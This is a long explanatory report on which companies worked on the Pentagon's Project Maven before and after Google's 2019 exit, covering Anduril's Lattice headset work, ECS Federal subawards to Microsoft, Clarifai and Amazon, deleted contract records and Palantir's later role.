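# Anduril and the other contractors on Project Maven after Google left

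## What did Google do on Project Maven, and who else was already there?

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to military intelligence data. It started in April 2017 with drone video and later expanded to satellite photographs, text and other material. Google joined in late 2017. After protests by its employees, it announced in June 2018 that it would leave, and it finished its work in March 2019. News reports then named several companies as its successor. Some of them had been working on Maven since before Google's role became public, so understanding the reports requires knowing who did what while Google was still there.

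### What the Pentagon wanted

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the programme on 26 April 2017 in a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team reported to the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, and its first job was to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to find and label things such as people and vehicles, a task called object detection, and alert analysts to them.

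Work had already seen a crude version, in a demonstration described in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who conceived the project and ran it until late 2021, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

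Drones such as the ScanEagle and the MQ-9 Reaper each produced terabytes of data a day. Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output. Nobody looked at most of the rest. The footage could be very valuable, because after a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But much of the daily work consisted of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, said in 2017 that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Cukor's stated goal was for one analyst to do two or three times as much work, starting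 with software that could recognise 38 classes of object.

Accounts of the first results conflict. In December 2017, just after the first algorithms reached analysts, Allen reported strong praise from users. In Manson's history, as Kraus summarises it, the special operators who received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They came round to it later, with help from a contractor, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson's account probably deserves more weight, because it draws on interviews with hundreds of people years after the event, while Allen wrote within weeks of the launch. Either way, the programme was still trying to get its software to work when Google joined.

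### Four kinds of work

Cukor told an industry audience in the summer of 2017 that no supplier could sell the Pentagon a finished AI system, and that his team would have to assemble one from elements with commercial partners. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, its own report of the talk, gives Cukor's list of those elements. They come down to four parts:

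1. Labelling data. A detection model learns from images in which people have already marked the objects. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or at another resolution.
2. Building detection algorithms. Developers train a model on the labelled images, give it to analysts, hear what it gets wrong and train it again.
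3. Supplying cloud computing. Training takes large clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculation. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on moving to the cloud, but according to Allen it had built none of that infrastructure for AI, so Maven had to start from scratch.
4. Building the screen. Analysts need a display that shows them the video together with what the software has found in it.

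Cukor also mentioned integration, the job of fitting all this into existing military systems, which cuts across the four.

A company can do one of these parts without being involved in the others. "Working on Project Maven" could mean renting out servers or training a model to recognise a pickup truck from 5,000 metres, and press reports at the time seldom specified which.

### How the money reached Google

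Google was a subcontractor on Project Maven. The government hired ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which paid Google to do part of the work. ECS Federal was the prime contractor, meaning that it signed the contract with the government and answered to it for the result.

Maven's team bought through the Army. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), a contracting officer at Army Contracting Command administered each contract, an official of the Army Research Laboratory managed it from day to day, and Maven's own chief monitored the technical work. The inspector general examined only awards made between September 2018 and February 2020, three of which went to ECS Federal. The award that covered Google very likely followed the same route from the Army to ECS Federal, but it dates from 2017, too early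 for the review to confirm this.

This chain made Google's involvement hard to see. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, explained the terms to colleagues in September 2017 emails that the press obtained the following spring. The contract ran through ECS, neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Jack Poulson, of the research group Tech Inquiry, pointed out in Marketplace's *Contracts between big tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) that federal procurement records for the work do not mention Google.

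Prime contractors also report their payments to subcontractors, known as subawards, and the government publishes them. Poulson (2021), in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, found that Google does not appear in these records either, even though the Pentagon had confirmed that it worked under ECS Federal. Google may have worked through another subcontractor. The records list Carahsoft, a reseller whose many suppliers include Google, as having delivered an object detection algorithm under ECS Federal, but Poulson could not establish that the algorithm was Google's. A subaward is therefore good evidence that a company worked on Maven, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it did not.

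A reporter for The Intercept (2019) requested the Pentagon's files on Google's part in Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department withheld all 5,000 pages it found. Most of what the public knows about Google's role therefore comes from leaks, the company's statements and Manson's interviews.

### Google's part, and its price

Google's public description of the job was modest. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the news in Gizmodo in March 2018. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its freely available machine learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

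Google's internal documents describe something closer to a custom engineering project. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on Black's emails and a work timeline. In October 2017, Shanahan visited a Google laboratory and met 50 members of the project team. The following week, Google staff went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software and were to start testing it in June 2018. The engineers mainly worked on detecting and classifying objects, with limited tracking, and were also improving the user interface with the military.

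So Google mainly did the second of the four parts, building algorithms, and contributed something to the fourth. Its share of the third is less clear. Black was pleased that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which suggests the company hoped to host military work. But Conger and Cameron noted in March 2018 that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for data classified as secret. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company maintained them for a time afterwards.

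The value of the contract is less clear than most retellings suggest. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. Black's emails put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. Gizmodo's reporters noted that cloud contracts usually charge by use, which would allow a low starting figure to grow, but it is a guess that this happened with Maven.

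The Intercept presented $250 million a year as the revenue Google expected once the work had grown. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." That could mean Google's income, but it seems at least as natural to read it as the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven, of which Google would have received part. Either way, Google's executives saw Maven as a way into much larger business. Black tied it directly to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to a contract worth up to $10 billion.

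Google confirmed its involvement on 6 March 2018, the day the story appeared (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). Several thousand employees signed a letter stating that Google "should not be in the business of war", about a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would keep working until the 18-month contract expired in March 2019 and would not renew it, The Intercept reported. Within a week the company published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, but it did not rule out all military contracts.

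Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons or surveillance in 2025, and in May 2026 it was one of seven companies with new agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

### The companies already on Maven

Google was never Maven's only supplier, and Maven's leaders did not want it to be. In October 2017, a month after Google won its contract, the Maven team held an industry day in Maryland. Air University's *Project Maven industry day pursues artificial intelligence for DoD challenges* reported that Shanahan discussed partnerships there with more than 300 people from companies and universities. The Pentagon refused to name its contractors, so the names known from this period come from reporters and the companies themselves.

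Clarifai, a New York startup of roughly a hundred people that made image-recognition software, is the best documented. The Pentagon hired it in the summer of 2017, before Google had signed, and about ten of its people worked on the project, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. Like Google, it analysed drone footage, but under a separate contract. The company confirmed its role in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* in June 2018, adding that it used the same version of its technology that any customer could buy. Amy Liu, a former employee, put the contract at $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not comment on the figure, and Liu was in a legal dispute with the company, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, Clarifai was earning about $1.2 million a month from Maven when Google, on Black's numbers, was earning about $0.8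 million.

DigitalGlobe, a Colorado satellite-imagery company, supplied both images and detection algorithms. In May 2018, Gizmodo cited a trade magazine's report that the company's algorithms had reached only 70 per cent accuracy by early that year. The government did most of the labelling, which was the first part of the work. More than a thousand analysts had marked up images, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for imagery and mapping, provided some of the training data. Cukor had also mentioned, but not named, a "significant data-labeling company".

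Microsoft was there too, but there is less evidence of its involvement. Kraus, following Manson, lists it with Google among the technology giants whose help Cukor sought early on. Google's protesting employees also believed Microsoft was involved. Their petition anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were "also participating" and rejected it as an excuse. Neither account makes clear which of the four parts Microsoft was doing at that stage.

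Amazon appears to have provided computing for Maven. According to one of the leaked Google emails from September 2017, Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud arm, "has some work loads" related to the project. Amazon had also competed for the contract that Google won, according to a Google executive who took part in the negotiations. Poulson told Marketplace in 2020 that Amazon, like Google, had contracted through ECS Federal.

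Nvidia and IBM also came up in 2018, but neither clearly belongs on the list of contractors. Nvidia, a chipmaker, promoted Maven at public events, and one of its vice presidents praised the project before Congress, but the company declined to tell Gizmodo whether it had a contract. It may only have sold the hardware. IBM said it had never had a contract for Maven, although the geospatial agency had approached it about taking part.

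No company controlled the display for Maven's detections when Google announced its exit. Early users mostly fed the detections into whatever software they already used to watch drone video. During 2018 Cukor began working with a few organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the data-analysis company Palantir, on a display built for Maven. Google's engineers had helped improve the interface, but their contract was for the algorithms behind it.

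## What is known about Anduril's work on Project Maven?

The evidence that Anduril worked on Maven comes mainly from one article, published in The Intercept on 9 March 2019, the month Google's contract ran out. *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* reported that Anduril Industries, a California defence startup then less than two years old, had won a Maven contract. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual reality firm Oculus to Facebook for more than $2 billion, founded Anduril in 2017 with Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and several others. Stephens and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, had both worked at Palantir, but the two companies are separate contractors.

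### What The Intercept found

According to documents the reporter had seen, Anduril began work on Maven in 2018. It was also supporting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a new Pentagon office set up to spread the use of AI through the armed forces. The company was developing a virtual reality system to show soldiers the battlefield. It had finished a first phase of research, and there were initial plans to use the system in the war in Afghanistan. Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon responded to requests for comment.

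The article contains little else about the contract, and it omits the contract's value and any description of the work for the JAIC. The reporter did not publish the documents or explain who wrote them, so readers cannot tell whether they were, for example, a contract, a progress report or a sales pitch. This matters most for the Afghan plan, because a company's pitch would be much weaker evidence that the military intended to go ahead. The subheading describes Luckey as already "deploying" headsets "for real battles", but the body of the article supports only a finished research phase and a plan.

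It is also unclear who was paying Anduril. The article describes a contract with the Pentagon, which suggests that Anduril was a prime contractor. But it describes Google's arrangement in the same terms, and Google was a subcontractor of ECS Federal, so Anduril could easily have been a subcontractor too.

### From sensors to headset

The virtual reality system used Lattice, Anduril's software for combining data from many sensors into one picture of an area. Luckey explained how Lattice works in November 2018 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He was describing the product in general, but his explanation and The Intercept's account of the Maven work together give a fairly clear idea of the system:

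1. Sensors on the ground and on autonomous helicopter drones watch an area.
2. Lattice merges their data into a three-dimensional model of the terrain and everything on it.
3. The software analyses the model, tags the objects in it and picks out what seems relevant.
4. It sends the result to people in the field. In the Maven project, soldiers would get a virtual view of the front lines, which they could use to identify potential targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat.

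Much of this already worked in some form. In a ten-week trial on the Mexican border, Lattice reportedly helped the government find and apprehend 55 people crossing it. Ward and Sottile (2019), reporting for NBC News, described a later demonstration near Irvine, California. A man walked into a distant valley, and within moments sensors on hillside towers used pattern-recognition algorithms to spot him. Remote cameras tracked him, and a large helicopter-like drone flew over for a closer look.

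The battlefield version was much more ambitious than spotting one man on open ground in California. Luckey told the Lisbon audience that future soldiers would be "superheroes who have the power of perfect omniscience over their area of operations". They would probably operate weapons remotely instead of carrying them. In Afghanistan, the software would have had to detect people who were trying to hide, and soldiers would have had to tell fighters from civilians in what it showed them.

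### The founders' case for military work

An August 2018 column in the Washington Post helps to date the start of Anduril's work. In it, Luckey and Stephens criticised Google's decision to leave the project, announced two months earlier. "We understand that tech workers want to build things used to help, not harm," they wrote, adding that they felt the same way. But they argued that shunning the military could have the opposite effect to the one the protesters intended, and that companies that wanted peace "should stand with, not against, the United States' defense community". In *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, Luckey wrote more bluntly that Silicon Valley needed to get smart on national security, which in many cases would mean "picking sides".

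Luckey explained in Lisbon that he saw China and Russia as the main danger, and abuse of the technology by Western democracies as a much smaller one. He had no hope that a "digital Geneva Convention" would stop China from watching its citizens or Russia from building weapons that fire without human intervention. He concluded that the United States had to lead, because "technological superiority is a prerequisite for ethical superiority."

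According to Fortune (2022), Luckey called the ideological objections of companies such as Google and Apple a "smoke screen" for their wish to keep access to the Chinese market. In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, he cited Google's exit from Maven again. In the interview that Fortune (2026) covered, he warned of a world in which technology executives had "more foreign policy power than the president of the United States".

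Maven fits this argument poorly because the Pentagon had other suppliers before Google left and the programme continued without it. Google's refusal did not give it a veto over policy. Critics of AI weapons also have worries that do not depend on who leads the race. The Intercept reported that ethics experts feared hackers could hijack autonomous weapons, or that an accident could start a war. Its reporter wrote that Luckey had not directly answered these concerns.

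Luckey and Stephens also left Anduril's own work on Maven out of their column. The Intercept reported that this work was beginning as the column went to print. The work was a relevant interest, though it does not make their argument wrong. Anduril may not have been free to disclose it, since its contract could have had publicity limits like those in Google's. But its founders did not have to use Maven as their example.

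### Did Anduril replace Google?

Some coverage presented Anduril as Google's successor. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* said, "Google might not support Project Maven, but Anduril will." Its writer acknowledged that there were no specifics about the contract, then explained that Maven uses machine learning to detect people in drone video. Readers would naturally conclude that Anduril had taken over that job, but The Intercept's description suggests a different one.

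| | Google | Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Video from military drones | Ground sensors and helicopter drones |
| Output | Labels on people, vehicles and other objects | A three-dimensional virtual view of the battlefield |
| Main users | Intelligence analysts | Soldiers at the front |
| Period | Late 2017 to March 2019 | From about August 2018; end date unclear |
| Value | $9 million or $15 million, depending on the account | The Intercept gave no figure |

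Lattice overlaps with Google's work on Maven in that it also has to detect objects. But a model that can spot a walking man from a hillside tower would probably do badly on footage shot from thousands of metres overhead, where he is only a few pixels. Lattice was therefore not an obvious substitute if Maven's team needed someone to keep improving Google's detectors. The dates do not suggest a handover either, since Anduril started around August 2018 and Google worked until March 2019, so both were on Maven for about seven months.

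US Customs and Border Protection later bought Google's cloud AI, through a reseller, to process thermal images from Anduril's border towers, according to a statement of work that Poulson obtained. The purchase was unrelated to Maven, but it shows that Anduril's sensors and Google's image analysis could complement each other as well as compete.

Anduril joined Project Maven at about the time Google decided to leave, but it worked on something else, so "replaced Google" describes its role poorly. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, also called it "questionable" to say that Palantir and Anduril had taken over the project from Google, because public records did not show what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing on it.

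### Other evidence of Anduril's role

At least one other report mentions Anduril's involvement. Around October 2019, Bloomberg journalists wrote in a profile of the company, which BloombergQuint carried, that it "recently began working on Maven". The profile includes comments from Anduril executives, so the journalists may have learned this from the company, but they may also have relied on The Intercept. The newsletter Tech Brew (2019) made the same claim that October, but its writer drew on Bloomberg's reporting, so it probably does not count as a third source.

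The Intercept's reporter also saw a hint in Luckey's Lisbon talk. After listing military bases and the border, Luckey said Anduril had systems "around some other infrastructure I can't talk about". This is weak evidence, because the remark sounds more like a description of guarding a sensitive site than of building headsets for Afghanistan.

Contract records are inconclusive. The Department of Defense Inspector General's list of direct Maven awards does not include Anduril, and neither does the list of Maven subcontractors in Poulson (2022), *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*. However, both lists are incomplete, and Google is missing from them too. The inspector general's list also begins in September 2018, so it would not include a contract that Anduril signed in August.

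Records of Anduril's work are more likely to have gaps because of how it sold to the Pentagon. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, funded the company in 2018. The unit mostly buys through "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract often used for prototypes. Poulson noted in 2021 that USAspending.gov, the public database he used to trace subcontractors, omits these agreements.

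Even so, Anduril's absence from Poulson's 2021 tables of Maven subcontractors is some evidence that it was not one, because he examined the company's military work in the same study and is unlikely to have overlooked a Maven payment to it. He did find a $1.8 million subaward to Anduril from November 2018 for "Deployment and evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Hardware". The money came through a Navy contract supporting the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which experiments with new equipment.

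This subaward probably paid for something like testing or security work at a Marine base, not for Maven. The date fits the Maven work, but the description does not mention Maven, and the prime contractor was a joint venture led by ManTech, not ECS Federal. Anduril tested a Lattice helicopter drone at Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, on 8 November 2018, and it had publicly acknowledged helping to guard two Marine bases. Anduril did not respond when Poulson asked about the subaward.

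Anduril very likely did some work on Maven. The Intercept's reporter had seen documents, and Bloomberg's journalists later wrote the same thing. The evidence for a large role is much weaker. Neither The Intercept's report nor Poulson's records include a price. It is also unclear whether any soldier in Afghanistan used the headsets before American forces left in August 2021.

### Anduril's growth since then

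Anduril has since become a major defence company. It had received only about $28 million for unclassified contracts by mid-2020, but its revenue in 2025 was about $2.2 billion, and investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026.

Anduril's largest agreement came in March 2026. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, reported that the US Army had signed a deal with the company worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. The Army has no obligation to spend the full amount. The deal also puts 120 to 130 existing orders under one contract, so not all of the business is new. The first new order was for $87 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. Every order will have a fixed price, so Anduril bears the extra cost if the work is more expensive than it expected.

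The Army deal centres on defending against drones. Mathews says Anduril has focused on anti-drone defence and border protection from the start, and does not mention Maven. The closest connection to Maven is Lattice, which Anduril used in its work on the project and still sells. Maven money may have helped develop Lattice, but that is a guess, and Anduril already had it running on the Mexican border and at Marine bases by the end of 2018.

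## Which companies were paid for the image-recognition and cloud work?

Anduril was building a battlefield display, so other companies had to keep Google's detection algorithms running after March 2019 and build new ones. More than 30 companies shared roughly $200 million in subawards for AI and data work under three Maven contracts. Microsoft received the most, about a sixth of the total.

### Google's own algorithms

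Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept in early 2019 that another technology company would take over the work. The new company, which Walker did not name, would do some of the work on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform", meaning ordinary rented computing without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the company. Walker did not explain what would run on Google's servers or how Google would earn money from them. If the plan went ahead, Google stopped building algorithms for Maven but still supplied some of the computing.

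According to Kraus's summary of Manson's history, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms while a different company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company, but the description fits Xnor.ai, a Seattle startup that specialised in image recognition on low-power devices. The Information reported in January 2020 that Apple had just bought Xnor.ai and ended the startup's work on Maven.

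Xnor.ai was almost certainly the company in Manson's account, since Apple is unlikely to have bought two Maven contractors within weeks and pulled both out. It is less certain that Walker meant Xnor.ai. According to GeekWire, The Information relied on one unnamed person, who also said that Xnor.ai had worked on Maven with Clarifai. Clarifai could therefore have been the company that took over from Google, with Xnor.ai as its partner. Apple declined to comment, and Xnor.ai's former investors were reluctant to discuss military contracts when Business Insider asked.

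It is unclear whether anyone maintained Google's algorithms after Apple stepped in. By then, Maven was already paying several other companies to build detectors.

### The direct contracts

The Department of Defense Inspector General listed five awards that Maven's team and the Army made between September 2018 and February 2020. Three were ECS Federal contracts code-named Pavement, Kubera and Bronze. The fourth was a contract with MORSE Corporation, and the fifth was a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions. The published report redacts each award's purpose and omits its value.

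Developers on Project Maven worked in 90-day "sprints" and produced an improved algorithm every six months, and officials met the contractors weekly. The inspector general concluded that Maven's team had supervised the contracts properly but had not written its methods down, which would cause trouble when staff left or another agency took over.

Other records reveal a little about the two smaller awards. Poulson found that Carnegie Mellon lobbied the government on Maven in the second quarter of 2018, while Google's employees were protesting against it. He also found a separate MORSE contract with the JAIC for image recognition from low altitude, to help protect troops. This work may resemble what MORSE did for Maven, but the inspector general's redactions make it impossible to check.

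Far more is known about ECS Federal's contracts, because ECS had to report its subawards. Poulson, a former Google AI researcher, analysed the contracts in *Easy as PAI* (2021), published four months before the inspector general's report. It covers Kubera and Pavement, as well as Avalanche, an ECS contract that began in April 2020, too late for the inspector general's review. It omits Bronze, so its totals are probably too low.

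Poulson had to infer that the three contracts were for Maven because the subawards to Microsoft and Amazon do not mention the project, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* noted when it relayed a Forbes report on his findings. Other subawards under the same contracts do mention Maven. One company, for example, received $1 million under Pavement to support Maven's work on high-altitude images and captured enemy material.

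This method could give wrong results if ECS used one contract for several unrelated projects. But the inspector general later named Kubera and Pavement as Maven contracts, which removes most of the doubt about them. All of the Microsoft and Clarifai money that Poulson found came through those two. The evidence linking Avalanche to Maven is weaker, because it relies on a small subaward for connecting Maven to another system.

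### What the subcontractors did

The table lists the main image-recognition companies from Poulson's analysis and a few smaller ones. It leaves out Palantir, which received $24.2 million for software licences.

| Company | Amount | Dates of subawards | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | July 2019 to October 2020 | Algorithms for drone video, including video of very wide areas |
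| Clarifai | $25.2 million | August 2019 to March 2021 | Algorithms for drone video and satellite images; facial recognition |
| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | February to October 2020 | Object detection in drone video; forecasting for the COVID-19 response |
| General Atomics | $12.4 million | May 2020 | A prototype "smart sensor" that applies AI to data where it is collected |
| Maxar | $11.7 million | October 2019 to December 2020 | Algorithms for satellite and radar images |
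| Scale AI | $5.6 million | March 2020 | Tools for labelling objects in drone video |
| IBM | $5.6 million | December 2019 to April 2020 | Statistical analysis and display software |
| CrowdAI | $3.7 million | December 2018 to December 2019 | Analysis of satellite images; detection of wildfires |
| Rebellion Defense | $1.3 million | January to March 2021 | Radar images and captured enemy material |

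Microsoft's work was the closest to Google's, and Microsoft received two to three and a half times as much, depending on which figure for Google is right. One subaward, from October 2020, paid Microsoft $12.4 million to develop drone-video models in "Sprint 3". If that covered a single 90-day sprint, Microsoft earned nearly as much in three months as Google was to earn in 18. Clarifai also had a subaward for drone video in Sprint 3, so Maven was paying at least two companies for the same kind of model at the same time.

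Forbes rounded Microsoft's and Amazon's subawards to $30 million and $20 million. Both companies had connections to Maven before the first subawards that Poulson found, and Amazon was already running some of Maven's computing in September 2017. Data Center Dynamics, drawing on the Forbes report, used the dates of those subawards when it wrote that the two companies "quietly took over" Maven contracts after Google left, with Microsoft starting in 2019 and Amazon in 2020. IBM said in 2018 that it had never had a Maven contract, but by the end of 2019 it was a subcontractor.

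### Who supplied the cloud?

Amazon's subawards were mostly for AI models, even though it is the largest cloud company. In *The quiet integration of 'Project Maven' and the Pentagon's cloud with 'Minotaur'*, Poulson describes an $8.9 million subaward to Amazon for an "edge ARM model". He thinks the model was image-recognition software that could run on processors aboard MQ-9 Reaper drones. A drone that processed video on board would have to send less of it to the ground.

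Amazon's cloud hosted parts of Maven. GATR Technologies, a communications company, received $1.9 million in October 2019 to move Maven's software and drone video into a cloud for secret data. Poulson identified the cloud as Amazon's by looking up its abbreviation in other contracts. A subsidiary of the German software company SAP managed Maven applications in the same cloud. None of the subaward descriptions he quotes covers the hosting itself, so the Pentagon may have paid Amazon for it under another contract.

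Amazon was probably the main cloud supplier for classified data, though the evidence on cloud computing is thinner than the evidence on algorithms. Pavement also paid for a transportable data centre at Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, so not all the computing was in Amazon's cloud. If Walker's plan went ahead, Google's servers also handled some of the work.

### Beyond drone video

Google's employees had protested against an AI system for drone video. By 2021, Maven covered much more than that.

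Maven's work with satellite images probably began before 2020 and grew that year. CrowdAI and another startup, Orbital Insight, had subawards for high-altitude images by December 2019, and DigitalGlobe had supplied Maven with satellite images and algorithms even earlier. Kraus, following Manson, dates Maven's training of models on satellite photographs to 2020.

Other subawards were for finding targets in radar images, recognising sounds and analysing documents. Maven's team also wanted software to sort captured enemy material, such as data from fighters' phones. Clarifai built a filter for explicit images in captured files and public data, and received money for the "Development of Facial Recognition". The description does not specify whose faces the software was meant to recognise, or whether soldiers ever used it.

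Several companies worked on what the Pentagon calls publicly available information, which includes social media. Intelligent Automation received $2.6 million to identify foreign networks online and describe the behaviour, backgrounds, relationships and locations of the people in them. Zignal Labs, a social media monitoring company, received $1.9 million to gather public data.

SocialTrendly, which trades as Blackbird.AI, received $3 million. Poulson notes that the company had published reports sorting Twitter accounts into political groups such as "Populist" and "Left Lean". Those reports are weak evidence about Maven, since the only work listed in the company's subaward is to "examine data and develop algorithms".

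Some of the money paid for work other than military intelligence. CrowdAI collected video of hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires, and $3 million of Amazon's total was for combining data for the National Guard and the military command responsible for North America. So the subaward totals overstate how much these companies earned from analysing enemy activity.

In its marketing, ECS Federal describes itself as Maven's "prime integrator" since the start and says it has fielded hundreds of algorithms for drone video, radar, satellite images and public information. ECS has an incentive to inflate that number, but the categories match the subawards.

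### What happened to Rebellion Defense's work?

Rebellion Defense received little money from Maven, but the press examined its results more closely than any other subcontractor's. Chris Lynch, who had run the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, co-founded the company in 2019. He thought Google should have stood by the military when Google employees objected. An early pitch to investors described Rebellion as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'". Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among its backers.

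Rebellion won a $700,000 subaward in March 2021 to speed up the processing of captured enemy material. According to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022), the company planned to spend five or six times that much on the job, hoping that success would bring in more business. Former employees said developers were frustrated by the terms and how little data they could see, and two of these former employees said Rebellion eventually stopped the work.

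Its other task was to add colour to radar images so that AI could label them more easily. Vox reported that a $650,000 project of this kind was still running in December 2022. But a former senior Pentagon official said that a similar $600,000 experiment for the JAIC had failed and the Pentagon had ended it. Rebellion disputed this without giving details. The failed experiment may have been the $600,000 subaward that Poulson found under Avalanche, although the two projects are close enough in size to be easily confused.

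Poulson later wrote that Rebellion's Maven contributions "were reported to have been a failure". That is slightly overstated, because one project was apparently still going. But there is no public evidence that anything Rebellion built for Maven reached regular use, and in spring 2023 the company laid off about a third of its staff.

### What the records miss

The subaward records are so incomplete that they omit Google. Google is unlikely to have sold its work through the reseller Carahsoft, because Carahsoft's subawards under the three contracts run from May 2020 to May 2021, well after Google had finished.

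A simpler explanation is that ECS probably paid Google under an earlier contract. Google signed up in September 2017, a year before the oldest of the three contracts began.

Xnor.ai is missing from Poulson's table too, although it worked on Maven while Kubera was running. It may have been working for Clarifai, in which case its payments would not appear, because ECS reported only the companies it paid itself. So neither Google nor Xnor.ai, the two companies most closely tied to Google's algorithms, appears in these records.

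Even when a company is listed, the description of its work may be too vague to be useful. SocialTrendly and four others together received almost $10 million to "examine data and develop algorithms". "Other transaction" agreements are even harder to trace because they appear only in a separate government database. Poulson reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that readers now have to log in and give their name and address to see them.

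In 2024, Poulson discovered that the government had deleted the public records for Pavement, worth $142 million, and for a related $52.25 million ECS contract to gather public and commercial data on an Army network. His organisation, Tech Inquiry, kept copies of the records. About two fifths of Microsoft's recorded Maven money and nearly half of Amazon's came through Pavement, so anyone who repeated Poulson's search today would get much lower totals.

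The Pentagon took ten days to explain the deletion, as Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, recounts. It cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most government purchases:

- Section 4.606(c) lists eleven kinds of contract that agencies can keep out of the public database. They include contracts whose details are classified or would compromise national security.
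- Section 4.606(d) covers agencies that are not subject to the regulation, such as the CIA.

The Pentagon refused to tell Poulson which exempt agency was involved, or whether the national security exceptions were the relevant part of the first provision.

The second provision is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's finding that officials had followed this same regulation for Pavement. An exempt agency may have contributed money or become involved later, but that is speculation. National security is the more plausible explanation, although the details had been public for about three years by then.

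### Did Palantir and Anduril take over?

Poulson objected to the claim that Palantir and Anduril had "taken over" Maven from Google, and the contracts support him on image recognition. Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon were all paid to build detection models for drone video, which had been Google's main job. The recorded payment to Palantir under these contracts was for software licences, and Anduril does not appear in them.

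Poulson's objection is less well supported for Maven as it was in May 2023, when he made it. The public records he relied on did not show that Amazon and Microsoft were still doing much work on the project. Their last known subawards date from October 2020, and Forbes reported that the work was due to end in October 2021. Palantir, meanwhile, had won large contracts directly from the Pentagon.

Microsoft and Amazon were both involved before Google left, and neither controlled the project, so "taken over" does not describe their role well either. ECS Federal had the most continuous role. It hired Google and then many of the companies that followed Google. In April 2026, under its new name, Everforth ECS (2026) was still advertising its work on Maven for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

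## How did Palantir become the dominant supplier?

On 11 December 2019, nine months after Google's contract ended, Business Insider reported that Palantir was working on Project Maven, citing an unnamed person familiar with the project. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) quotes the report as saying that Palantir was helping the Defense Department "to build artificial intelligence that can analyze video feeds from aerial drones". Palantir keeps its clients' names quiet even internally, and its staff called this project "Tron", after the 1982 film.

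That passage does not mention Google or a handover. The claim that Palantir had succeeded Google appears in later coverage. The Next Web put "took over" in its headline, and a day later AI News (2019) wrote that Palantir "took up" the contract after Google dropped out. Neither outlet offered evidence that Palantir had received Google's contract or its task, and ECS Federal was already paying Microsoft to build drone-video algorithms. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, still says that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew.

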